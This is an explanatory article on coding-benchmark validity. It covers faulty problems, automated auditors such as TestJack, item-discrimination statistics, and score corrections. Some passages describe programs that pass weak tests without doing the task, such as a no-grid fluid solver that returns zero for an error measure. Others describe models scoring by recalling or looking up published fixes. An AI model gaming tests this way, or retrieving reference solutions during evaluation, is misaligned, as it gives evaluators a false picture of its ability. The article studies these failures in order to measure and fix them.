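If a solution has no function of that name in that place, Python stops at this line with an import error and runs none of the tests in the file, including any that would have looked at the diagram. The error message is strong evidence for a reviewer because it shows that the solution failed before the tests examined its behaviour. The fault belongs to the largest group in the table, tests that enforce implementation details.

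The SymPy problem belongs to the second group. Its description reports a bug in `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, x = 0 is a solution, but the function leaves it out. The description gives the example `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, whose result should include 0.

A solver can fix this by adding a check for whether p divides a. But the developers' original change also closed two other issues and, according to their summary, added support for composite (non-prime) values of p, which takes much more work. When p is prime, at most two values of x below p have squares that leave a given remainder, but when p = 15, four values (2, 7, 8 and 13) have squares that leave remainder 4. The description doesn't include this requirement, but the tests cover all three issues.

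The two faults need different repairs. The pylint tests could check the diagram without importing the helper, which would let many existing solutions pass. Repairing the SymPy problem would mean either removing the extra tests or adding the missing requirements to the description. Adding the requirements would make the problem fair but considerably harder.

### From 59.4% to 16.4%

The 59.4% describes the problems that OpenAI selected because o3 struggled with them. It would be a mistake to apply it to all of SWE-bench Verified, which would imply 297 faulty problems. The audit found 82, and

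82 / 500 = 16.4%.

If the reviewers were right about those 82, this is a minimum, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems. o3 solved those consistently, so few of them can have tests that reject every reasonable solution. They could still have weak tests, or leave out a detail that o3 could guess or had seen in training.

Selecting problems by model failures made the review much more efficient. If the other 362 problems had no faults, a random sample of 138 would have contained about 23 faulty problems instead of 82.

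The same method can give a very different rate of invalid problems on another benchmark. When Zheng and colleagues checked the 115 UniCode problems that every model had failed, they removed only 7.8% as invalid. UniCode had few faulty problems, so most of the failures were on valid ones. Someone has to read the failed problems before a long list of them can count as evidence of a bad benchmark.

### Solvability checks before release

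Benchmark makers can run the same kind of check before they publish. *SWE-JOURNEY* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tencent benchmark of 30 long programming projects divided into 594 subtasks. The language model GLM-5.2 wrote the subtasks' descriptions, reference solutions and tests. Each subtask builds on the previous ones, so a model could fail a later subtask only because of an earlier mistake. To prevent this, the team applied the reference solutions for all earlier subtasks before each attempt.

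DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a fairly cheap model, had up to four attempts at each subtask. If all four failed, GLM-5.2 had up to four more. Together, the two models solved 77.7% of the subtasks. People then examined the rest and judged 8.2% of all subtasks to be underspecified. The team rewrote the descriptions of these subtasks without revealing the tests. It attributed the remaining 14.1% to the models' limits and left them unchanged.

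A pass by GLM-5.2 is weaker evidence in this check because it also wrote the problems. If it left a detail out of a description, it may well assume the same detail when it solves the subtask. Another company's model would better test whether the description is complete.

Deng and colleagues looked again at the initially unsolved subtasks after their main experiments, in which a model played the part of a user and discussed the work with the model being tested. When the simulated user was an expert software architect, each of these subtasks that the experiments covered was solved by at least one model, and 93.33% of them were solved by at least three. Models can therefore produce passing solutions with expert guidance, but some of the subtasks could still be unsolvable from the written description alone, because the simulated user could inspect the code, check which tests passed and give feedback.

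*E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from Meta with 186 tasks. In each task, a model has to build a complete software project from a written specification. A solution must pass every test, so a single unfair test can make a whole task unsolvable. The team used two kinds of review to find such tests before release. In the first, one model judged the tests without seeing the specification, and another compared the tests with the specification without seeing the original project. In the second, coding agents attempted the tasks, and a reviewing model examined each failed test to decide whether the program or the test was wrong. Another model then repaired the faults, and the team repeated the process for several rounds.

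To see what faults remained, the team repeated the second review on one full run from each of four models, 744 attempts in total. Claude Opus 5, acting as the judge, found that a fault in the task had caused at least one failed test in 29 attempts (3.9%). Of these, 16 (2.2% of all attempts) would have passed if those failed tests had been ignored. The other 13 would still have failed because of the model's own errors.

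These percentages are of all attempts, including successful ones. Judging by the four models' average scores, about 384 of the 744 attempts failed, so the judge flagged a problem with the task in roughly 7.6% of failed attempts. The table compares this rate with the other reviews of failures.

| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Who judged | Share with a fault in the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 problems | Engineers | 59.4% |
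| SWE-Journey | About 132 subtasks | People | About 37% |
| AutoCodeBench | 1,745 problems | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 31% |
| UniCode | 115 problems | People | 7.8% |
| E2E-SWE | About 384 attempts | Claude Opus 5 | About 7.6% |

The rates are not directly comparable. The E2E-SWE figure counts attempts, so one faulty task can appear up to four times. It also comes from after the team had repaired the faults it knew about, while the SWE-Journey figure comes from before repairs.

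### Auditing agents

The reviews described so far used failures from particular models on particular benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a general tool that can also examine problems nobody has attempted. One AI agent downloads a benchmark and arranges its files in a standard format. A second agent, the auditor, reads each problem's description, tests and reference solution. For every fault it reports, it must cite the relevant files, explain how the fault would affect the results and suggest a repair.

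The auditor has two modes. In static mode, it reads only the problem. In trajectory mode, it also reads the record of a model's attempt and the test results, which can reveal faults that appear only when the code runs.

To separate unclear problems from hard ones, the auditor imagines giving the description to five competent developers who cannot see the tests. If most of them would write solutions that the tests reject, the problem has a fault. Difficulty alone is not a fault, and neither is a vague description if the expected approach is standard in the field. Missing information is a minor fault if a developer could work it out with some research, and a major fault if no amount of expertise would be enough. The instructions specifically cover tests that import a helper function the description never names, as in the pylint problem.

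Wang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to run the static audit on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The audit flagged major faults in 25.7% of all tasks and 14.1% of coding tasks. The rate varied widely between coding benchmarks, for example 34% for Aider's polyglot benchmark but under 2% for LiveCodeBench Pro.

The team checked samples of the reports by hand. In the table, "strict" means the auditor identified the right fault, and "partial" also counts reports that were roughly right but described the fault differently.

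| Reports checked | Number | Strictly correct | At least partially correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major faults from static mode, 12 benchmarks | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Minor faults from static mode, 12 benchmarks | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major faults from trajectory mode, SWE-bench Verified | 25 | 92% | 96% |

These figures measure precision, the share of reported faults that are real. To estimate recall, the share of real faults that the auditor finds, the team used Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks whose maintainers had independently fixed 21 issues that could mislead a model. In trajectory mode, the auditor found 14 of them exactly (66.7%) and 17 at least partially (81.0%). It also reported faults in 11 tasks that the maintainers had not changed. The team reviewed 11 of these reports by hand, covering the seven tasks with major faults, and confirmed eight exactly and one partially.

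SWE-bench Verified is a harder test for static mode. The auditor reported major faults in both the pylint and the SymPy problem without looking up the projects' history or searching the web. Across all 500 problems, however, it reported major faults in only 21 and minor ones in another 36. OpenAI's engineers had found 82 problems with material faults. The auditor therefore missed at least 25 of those 82, or at least 61 if only its major reports count.

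Seeing an attempt at a task seems to help find faults. On eight benchmarks that the team audited in both modes, the share of tasks rated as having major faults was on average 8.5 percentage points higher in trajectory mode. But the two modes often disagreed. Static mode gave a major rating to only about half of the tasks that trajectory mode did, so the choice of mode strongly affects which problems an evaluator would remove.

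Evaluators could afford to use both. A static audit averaged about $0.60 per task, and $0.42 on SWE-bench Verified. At the average price, auditing the 968 AutoCodeBench problems that no model solved would cost about $580. People could then concentrate on the problems the auditor flagged. The UniCode reviewers took 10 to 20 minutes per problem. At that pace, reading the 326 unsolved problems in AutoCodeBench's six reviewed languages would take 54 to 109 hours.

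### Statistical flags

An evaluator can also look for suspicious problems without reading them, using only a table of which models passed which problems. Strong models should pass a valid problem more often than weak ones. If weak models pass a problem and strong models fail it, the problem may be broken.

A common measure is item discrimination, which *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) defines as the correlation between the models' results on one problem and their total scores on all the other problems. The table gives an invented example with six models and four problems.

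| Score on the other problems | Valid, hard problem | 29 days expected for 1900 | Function name missing | Unstated error message required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| 80% | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| 70% | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| 60% | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| 50% | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| 40% | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| Correlation | 0.88 | −0.88 | 0 | undefined |

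The three strongest models apply the century rule, so they fail the mislabelled problem, while the models that omit the rule pass it. Passing this problem therefore has a clear negative correlation with model strength. Passing the problem with the missing name depends on luck, so its correlation is zero. The correlation is undefined for the last problem because every model got the same result.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, explain when a negative value should cause suspicion. They start from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. If that score captures everything the benchmark reveals about a model's ability, the chance of passing any problem must rise with ability. The correlation between results on any two problems must then be zero or more, apart from chance variation. A clearly negative value means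 that either the problem is faulty or the benchmark measures more than one ability.

They tested this on nine benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. For each one, they ranked the questions by how poorly models' results on them correlated with results on the other questions, and experts checked the 50 most suspicious. In the best case, 84% of the 50 had real faults. One flagged question asked for the total cost of some popsicles and ice cream bars. The grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so it penalised models that wrote prices the way the question did.

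*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* uses a more elaborate version of the same idea. For each question, it fits two curves to the results of 114 models, one in which the chance of matching the reference answer approaches 100% as ability rises and one in which it falls towards zero. If the second curve fits better, the reference answer is probably wrong. Of the 200 questions this method ranked as most suspicious, GPT-5.4 judged 95% to be mislabelled. Ranking questions by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the reference answer reached 91.5%, so most of the benefit comes from using strong models' answers. Both percentages depend on GPT-5.4's judgement of which labels were wrong.

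Both studies used questions with fixed answers, and the method has extra difficulties with code. One problem that Sharifloo and colleagues tested involves scanning every address in a computer network. Claude Sonnet 4 skipped two addresses that networks conventionally reserve, and failed. Llama-3.3-70B, a weaker model on the other three benchmarks, scanned all the addresses, as the description specified, and passed. If the description was clear, a statistical flag on this problem would be a false alarm, because the stronger model had not followed the description.

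A valid problem can also look suspicious because it requires an unusual skill. In AutoCodeBench, a generally weak model that is good at Racket could pass Racket problems that stronger models fail. Calculating the correlations separately for each language would reduce this effect but leave fewer problems to compare.

The number and variety of models matter too. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because related models tend to make the same mistakes. AutoCodeBench's preprint falls short of this, with results for 45 configurations, 17 of them from the Qwen family.

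The last column of the table shows the most serious limitation for checking a performance ceiling. Problems that no model solves all have the same pass and fail results, so correlations cannot rank AutoCodeBench's 968 unsolved problems. Similarly, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* had to set aside 1,685 questions (8%) before fitting its curves because all the generative models gave the same answer.

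The models' programs contain more information than the pass and fail results. An evaluator could run the failed programs on the test inputs and compare their outputs. If models from several companies all return 28 days for February 1900 while the test expects 29, a reviewer should look at that problem first. If their outputs are all different, the problem is more likely to be hard or vague. For AutoCodeBench, this would only require saving the models' programs and running them again.

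### Excused errors and unexamined passes

A model that judges failures may excuse real errors. Ding and colleagues warn that the many requirements in their specifications interact, so the judge may miss that a tested behaviour follows from several passages read together. It would then call the test unfair when the tested model had made a mistake. If the judge wrongly excused just 5% of the roughly 384 failed attempts, those errors would account for about 19 of the 29 failures it attributed to faulty tasks. The judge, Claude Opus 5, was also one of the four models tested, so it could repeat its own misreadings when judging its attempts.

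An evaluator could measure this by giving the judge failures whose cause is already known. The evaluator could collect programs with confirmed mistakes on problems that experts have carefully checked, then count how often the judge blames the problem. For a test that seems too strict, the evaluator could also require a working program that meets the description but fails the test. Such a program is much better evidence than a written argument that the test is unfair.

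The other weakness is that reviewers who look only at failures never examine the problems that models pass. A model may pass a problem with weak tests despite writing incorrect code, or pass an underspecified problem by guessing the missing detail. If reviewers remove faulty problems only from the failures, the corrected score is therefore a maximum, like Claude Opus 4.1's 64.3% on AutoCodeBench.

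Wang and colleagues found that removing the tasks their auditor flagged raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. This does not confirm that the flags were right, because removing valid but difficult tasks would also raise scores. They also checked whether the auditor in trajectory mode was just flagging tasks the model had failed. On most of the benchmarks they compared, the auditor flagged at least as many passed tasks in trajectory mode as in static mode, so failure alone does not explain the extra flags.

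Reviewing a small random sample of passed problems would fill much of this gap. If engineers examined a random 60 of the 362 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI left out and found no faults, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the 362 (about 18 problems) were faulty. The faulty share of the whole benchmark would then lie between 16.4% and about 20%.

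## Tests that accept wrong solutions

Tests that accept a wrong program make a problem look solved, so an audit of failures misses them. Such tests seem to be common. In a 2026 audit of five software engineering benchmarks, 34.4% of the passing attempts broke a requirement of their task.

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* describes an extreme case. A fluid dynamics task seemed to require a numerical solver, which divides space into a grid and approximates the flow at each point. A 134-line program with no grid got full marks by evaluating exact formulas printed in the task description and always returning zero for one of the error measures. The three strongest models wrote real solvers, but their scores are not evidence of that ability, because the tests didn't require a solver.

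### Correcting a score for both kinds of error

The formula from the earlier SWE-Bench Pro example also works in reverse, giving a model's true success rate. With p for that rate, r for the false rejection rate and w for the false acceptance rate, the observed score is

s = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)w.

Solving for p gives

p = (s − w) / (1 − r − w),

provided that r and w add up to less than one.

Zhou and colleagues found that HardTests, an existing set of generated tests for contest problems, rejected 25.8% of correct submissions and accepted 12.1% of wrong ones. If a model scores 60% with these tests, its true success rate is (0.600 − 0.121) / (1 − 0.258 − 0.121), or about 77%.

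The two errors cancel when pr = (1 − p)w, which happens at p = w/(r + w). For HardTests, this value of p is 31.9%. The table compares a model at this value with a weaker and a stronger one.

| True success rate | Observed score | Wrong verdicts | Share of passing solutions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0% | 18.3% | 13.5% | 59% |
| 31.9% | 31.9% | 16.5% | 26% |
| 77.1% | 60.0% | 22.7% | 5% |

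In the middle row, the score is exactly right, but about one verdict in six is wrong and a quarter of the passing solutions don't work. Anyone using the tests to choose a program or to reward a model during training would rely on those verdicts. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out at only one success rate. The tests shrink a true 10-point difference between any two models to 6.2 points.

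Errors in the estimates of r and w carry over into the corrected score. For the strongest model in the table, an error of one point in r shifts the corrected score by about 1.2 points, while the same error in w shifts it by 0.4. For the weakest model, an error in w matters much more than one in r. The formula cannot correct a performance ceiling, which pools attempts by many models.

### Measuring how good the tests are

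In 2023, the EvalPlus project added extra tests to HumanEval, which lowered pass rates by 15%, according to Ma and colleagues. Researchers have since built collections of programs known to be correct or wrong to measure how accurate the tests are, and some now write new tests for each passing solution.

Programming contests are convenient for this because the contest sites have already judged many submissions. Zhou and colleagues took 7,538 problems with 26 human submissions each, half of them correct, and compared the verdicts of five sets of tests with the contest sites' verdicts.

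| Tests | Agreement with official verdicts | Correct submissions rejected (r) | Wrong submissions accepted (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 72.9% | 46.3% | 7.7% |
| CodeContests+ | 79.9% | 31.6% | 8.6% |
| TACO | 80.7% | 26.9% | 11.5% |
| HardTests | 81.0% | 25.8% | 12.1% |
| AutoCode | 91.1% | 14.1% | 3.7% |

Among the four older sets, those that reject fewer correct programs also accept more wrong ones. Invalid test inputs probably explain part of this. An input that breaks the problem's rules can crash any program, so using it as a test can reject correct programs as well as wrong ones.

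AutoCode, Zhou and colleagues' own system, lowers both rates. A model first writes three candidate programs for checking whether an input is allowed, and the system chooses one by comparing them on 40 sample inputs, 30 of which break a rule only slightly. The model then generates small inputs exhaustively, large random and extreme inputs, and inputs designed to make inefficient programs run out of time. Another program compares the outputs, which matters when a problem has several right answers.

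On a second set of 720 recent problems, AutoCode's verdicts matched 98.7% of the official ones, with r at 1.2% and w at 1.3%. But only 85.6% of the problems had no wrong verdicts. The other 104 or so had about 300 wrong verdicts between them. If these had been spread at random across all 720 problems, about 250 would have had at least one.

The better result on the second set may not mean that the method works better on recent problems, because Zhou and colleagues also used a newer model to write the tests and took the submissions from models instead of people. Ma and colleagues found that models' errors tend to be more alike than human errors, and that tests built mainly from model-generated data miss many more human errors. A low value of w measured on model submissions may therefore not hold for human programs, or for a future model that makes different mistakes.

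Even a popular benchmark can have weak tests. Ma and colleagues took model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to the programming site LeetCode, which rejected 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones.

Adding more random tests helps less than one might expect, because many of them catch the same mistakes. Let d be the average chance that one test catches a given wrong program, and c the average correlation between tests. By Ma and colleagues' approximation, n tests are worth only n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. As n grows, this approaches 1/c, so the share of wrong programs caught levels off at

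1 − (1 − d)^(1/c).

If d is 10% and c is 0.1, the limit is about 65%, no matter how many tests one adds. In an experiment on problems from the contest site AtCoder, 100 random tests caught 82.85% of wrong submissions.

Ma and colleagues' method, SAGA, caught about 94% of wrong solutions with 50 tests. It gives a model correct human solutions, failed submissions, and the same users' later corrections. The model compares each failed program with its correction, then writes inputs that target that kind of mistake. On 101 problems shared with LiveCodeBench, SAGA's tests lowered average scores by a relative 9.56%, and two Qwen models swapped places in the ranking.

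These results depend heavily on which wrong programs researchers use. A collection with many copies of the same obvious bug makes tests look good. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (Luo et al., 2026) used wrong programs chosen to represent distinct patterns of error, and the best test generators caught only about 60% of them.

Good tests must also accept correct programs. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that tests written entirely by models, including the expected results, accepted only 4% to 44% of correct solutions. If known correct solutions had already passed a test suite, it rejected at most 5% of other correct solutions. The other suites rejected 58% to 92%. *AInsteinBench* (2025), a benchmark of scientific software tasks, addresses both faults by adding cases where the tests are too weak and removing tests that require one particular implementation.

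Official verdicts can also be wrong. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), a blog post about a study by Xie and colleagues, reports verified logic bugs in 2.9% of 20,375 submissions that AtCoder had accepted. If a new test caught such a bug, Zhou and colleagues' comparison would count it as a false rejection. AutoCode's error rates on the 720 problems may therefore be about as small as this kind of comparison can reliably measure.

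### TestJack's audit of passing attempts

Software engineering benchmarks rarely have a large stock of judged submissions. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, present a tool that instead looks for mistakes in each passing attempt and writes tests to confirm them. It works in four steps:

1. An AI agent breaks the task description into separate requirements and notes which ones the official tests cover.
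2. The agent examines the submitted code for likely violations, including code that the official tests never run and answers written directly into the program.
3. For each suspected violation, it writes a test. The reference solution must pass this test and the submission must fail it.
4. A second agent compares the test with the description, without using the reference solution to infer requirements, and discards the test if it demands something the description does not.

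Each of the last two steps makes up for a weakness in the other. A test based only on the description may expect the wrong result, and one based only on the reference solution may reject a solution over a harmless difference, such as the wording of an error message.

Yao and colleagues applied the tool to 4,487 passing attempts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. The last column below is calculated from their counts, on the assumption that every attempt that failed the official tests was wrong.

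| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Passing attempts found wrong | Score before and after | Wrong attempts accepted (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% | 26.8% |
| SkillsBench (13 tasks) | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% | 25.0% |
| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks) | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% | 22.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% | 23.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% | 23.5% |
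| All | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% | 26.1% |

The share of passing attempts found wrong varies sevenfold, but w is close to one quarter on every benchmark. SWE-bench Verified looks best in the third column mainly because the models submitted few wrong solutions for its tests to accept. Its true w is probably higher than 23.8%, since OpenAI found that many of its problems reject correct solutions, so some of the failed attempts must have been right. The overall 34.4% depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied four fifths of the attempts found wrong, even though its makers wrote its tests from scratch to avoid this fault.

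Another audit counted problems instead of attempts. According to *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Rajan found that the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks in SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym accept a wrong solution, which indicates how many problems need better tests. TestJack's 7.6% indicates how much such gaps inflated the scores of particular models. The two results are compatible because a problem's tests can accept a wrong solution that models seldom submit.

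One DeepSWE task is to give httpx, a Python library, a new way to store web cookies. A cookie marked "Secure" should be sent only over encrypted connections. One model's program lost this mark when it imported cookies from an older format, so it could send a private cookie over an unencrypted connection. The official tests covered importing an ordinary cookie and receiving a Secure cookie from a website, but not importing a Secure cookie.

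TestJack also counts much smaller violations. In another attempt at the same task, the program sent Secure cookies over encrypted WebSocket connections as well as HTTPS, although the description allowed only HTTPS. Many users might find that program useful, but the corrected scores count it as wrong because they measure strict compliance with the description.

### How precise TestJack is

Yao and colleagues also built a cheaper version, which audits only a few attempts per task and reuses the resulting tests on the rest. On DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, it cost $4,037, about 15% as much as the full audit, and found 72.4% of the attempts that the full audit had found wrong. Looking at real submissions was essential, since SWE-ABS, a method that strengthens the tests before seeing any submission, found only 9.9%.

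The cheaper version's precision was 49.2%, meaning the full audit agreed with about half of its rejections. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between the two versions to unclear task descriptions. The full audit could also have missed some real mistakes, because it examines each attempt separately and makes at most three rounds of tests. Yao and colleagues do not report how often people agree with TestJack. On DeepSWE, the two versions rejected 43.5% and 64.0% of the passing attempts, so the choice of version greatly affects the scores.

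Human review of a random sample would help settle this. METR's study of SWE-bench offers a good design. Project maintainers reviewed changes that had passed the tests, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. METR then adjusted for the maintainers' strictness using their verdicts on the original human changes.

### Unclear requirements in DeepSWE

Sometimes an attempt differs from the reference solution in a way the description doesn't clearly settle. If the description states a requirement, TestJack rejects every attempt that breaks it. If the requirement is only implied, TestJack checks how often each model's passing attempts meet it. If more than half of the models usually miss it, TestJack treats this as a fault in the description and does not reject attempts for missing it.

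By this rule, 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks (25.7%) have underspecified descriptions. This is an unusual use of "underspecified", because the official tests do not check the unclear behaviour. The tasks are therefore not cases of false rejection, but they would be if someone added TestJack's tests to the benchmark without clarifying the descriptions.

One of these tasks involves software that monitors websites. After a failure, a site counts as recovered once it passes a set number of checks in a row, and the program must then report the recovery along with its current counters. The description doesn't specify whether the counter of successful checks should be reset to 0 before or after this report. When two successful checks are needed, the reference solution reports 0, while all seven passing attempts report 2. Either answer is reasonable, and one more sentence in the description would resolve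 the ambiguity.

Counting models is a rough way to decide whether a description is clear. Yao and colleagues point out that models may misread a description in the same way, or may skip a requirement they understand, because their training rewarded only behaviour that tests checked. Some of the 29 descriptions could therefore be clear enough for a careful programmer.

### What AutoCodeBench's review left open

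Running the reference solution supplies outputs only for the inputs that the model chose, so it cannot guarantee that the tests are complete. Chou and colleagues nevertheless write that their approach "guarantees correctness and completeness of test cases". The annotators tolerated missing boundary cases and gave each problem a single yes or no, so their results do not show how many approved problems had known gaps.

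Without an estimate of w, the share of wrong solutions that the tests accept, we can't tell whether AutoCodeBench's scores are too high or too low. The tests would reject 12.4% of correct solutions if the tests for every faulty problem rejected all correct programs and the 87.6% accuracy applied to all 20 languages. In that case, Claude Opus 4.1's score of 55.4% would be corrected to 63% if the tests accepted no wrong solutions, 59% if they accepted 10% of them, and 49% if they accepted 25%. The published score would be about right if they accepted 15%.

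The performance ceiling has the same weakness. At least one model passed the tests on 2,952 problems, but nobody knows how many of these problems a model solved correctly. Each problem has 9.6 tests on average, so some mistakes have probably gone unnoticed. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, 20 random tests caught 77.84% of wrong human submissions, and every wrong submission for only 12.36% of the problems. AutoCodeBench's inputs include deliberate edge cases and its problems are of a different kind, so its tests could catch a larger or smaller share of wrong programs.

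Tests that accept wrong solutions would be fairly easy to measure, because every problem already has a reference solution. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes how a model can search for inputs on which a submitted program and a trusted reference program give different results. Tencent could do this for the programs that passed AutoCodeBench's tests, using only inputs that the problem descriptions allow. A person would then have to read the description to decide which program was right. Sometimes the model's program would be right, which would reveal an error in the reference solution that the original review missed.

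## When models score higher than the share of valid problems

Models have scored higher than the share of valid problems on two of the most widely used coding benchmarks, so they must have passed some faulty problems. Removing the problems in which OpenAI found serious faults leaves 83.6% of SWE-bench Verified, but one model scored 95.5%. OpenAI estimates that about 70% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are sound, but the best models pass about 80%. Some of the extra passes are due to weak tests, and others came from models that remembered or looked up the published solutions.

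### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 500 problems. If no model could pass these, the highest possible score would be 418/500, or 83.6%. The best score was 80.9% when OpenAI published this audit in February 2026. By June, several Anthropic models had scored well above 83.6%, according to a table R&D World (2026) compiled from the developers' own reports.

A model that fails only 23 problems must have passed at least 59 of the 82 faulty ones (82 − 23 = 59). The table shows this subtraction for four scores.

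| Model | Score | Problems failed | Faulty problems passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in February 2026 | 80.9% | 96 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 57 | 25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 31 | 51 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 23 | 59 |

OpenAI's reviewers may have been too strict, since they also counted extremely difficult but solvable problems as faulty. But the conclusion holds even with a much lower fault rate. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how the research group runs the benchmark, gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the problems have errors. This would put the limit between 90% and 95%, still slightly below Mythos 5's score. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

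OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its auditors considered almost impossible, so the zero in the first row does not mean that models passed only valid problems.

### Remembered solutions

OpenAI gives an example of such a pass on a problem from Django, a framework for building websites. The tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1 or 4.2. It identified the code as coming from the development of version 4.1 and correctly predicted that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

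GPT-5.2 could have learned this from Django's public release notes without seeing SWE-bench, so keeping a benchmark's problems out of the training data would not prevent passes of this kind. A model trained years after a bug report can have learned how the developers eventually dealt with the bug, which someone working from the description alone could not know.

OpenAI also looked for contamination more systematically. It gave GPT-5 the description, reference solution and tests for each problem in SWE-bench Verified, and had it question three models about the problem over 15 turns, adapting its approach to their answers. One judge model rated how much specific information each answer contained. For the strongest cases, another judge model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

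All three models could reproduce details of some problems:

- GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact change to a Django login function after seeing part of the description.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment in the code of Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash gave the corrected rule for valid Django usernames when it had only the problem's ID.

These examples show that the models had seen at least some of the problems or solutions, but not how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI does not report what share of the problems each model remembered. A model may also recall a solution under persistent questioning without using it in an ordinary attempt. The `edit_only` case is better evidence of an effect on scores, since GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter while solving the problem.

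One way to estimate the effect is to remove the problems that a model seems to have memorised and recalculate its score. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, a blog post, quotes Anthropic's note that its screening flagged some problems in its SWE-bench evaluations, and that Claude Opus 4.7 still improved on Opus 4.6 after these were removed. This supports the claim that the newer model is better. But the post points out that Anthropic published only the full score, not the flagged problems or the score without them, so outsiders cannot compare its results on the reduced set with another company's.

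### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks come from more actively maintained projects and usually require larger changes. The same questioning had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete reference solution word for word. But OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, after auditing the 731 public tasks. By then, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

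An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks based on their descriptions, tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final judgement. In the other, five experienced software engineers formed an opinion of each task from its description, tests and reference solution before seeing the automated analysis.

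| Estimate | Broken tasks | Share of all 731 | Broken tasks passed at a score of 80.3%, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and researcher | 200 | 27.4% | 56 |
| OpenAI's overall estimate | about 219 | about 30% | 75 |
| Engineers | 249 | 34.1% | 105 |

The last column is the number of broken tasks minus the 144 tasks that the best model failed. With OpenAI's overall estimate, the result is about 10% of the benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a slightly higher score of 81.2% in September, which adds about seven tasks to each minimum.

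The true number of broken tasks could be higher, because people did not review the other 445. The filter may easily have missed weak tests that models passed without difficulty. Since the number of failures is fixed, each additional broken task would raise the minimum number of passes on broken tasks by one.

The engineers may also have overcounted the broken tasks. They saw only tasks that the filter had already flagged, so they may have expected to find faults. Mixing in some unflagged tasks would have measured this effect and shown how many broken tasks the filter missed.

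The share of broken tasks also depends on the rule for combining the engineers' opinions. "Not broken" was never the most common label for a flagged task, yet the engineers' total of 249 leaves out 37 of the 286. Perhaps OpenAI required a certain severity or level of agreement. If all 286 were broken, the share would be 39.1%.

### How models pass broken tasks

Broken tasks are easiest to pass when their tests are weak. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. The model has to add a cache, which stores data for quick reuse, but the tests check only how it handles errors. A program passes even if its function for reading the cache always reports failure and its function for writing to the cache does nothing.

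OpenAI's "broken" category includes tasks with weak tests, so a score above 70% is less strange than it would be if every broken task rejected correct solutions. But weak tests cannot explain all of the extra passes. Insufficient test coverage was the label engineers chose most often for about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark. Even if the best model passed all of these, it must also have passed at least 36 of the roughly 180 other broken tasks the engineers found, because it failed only 144 tasks in total. The same calculation with the agents' figures gives a minimum of 26.

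Many of the invalid problems are underspecified or have tests that accept only one implementation. A model that has learned the project's conventions is more likely to produce the expected name or structure, or it may have memorized the original solution.

Some tests require a wrong answer. In another flipt task, an "is not one of" rule should return true for a value missing from a list, but the tests require false. The original developers had written the rule incorrectly and fixed it later. A careful solver would fail this task, while a model that had memorized the developers' first version would pass.

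A model that looks up the published fix can pass a problem with any kind of fault, because the fix is the reference solution and passes the tests however unfair or mistaken they are. A model that could always find the fix would therefore score close to 100%, whatever share of the problems was valid.

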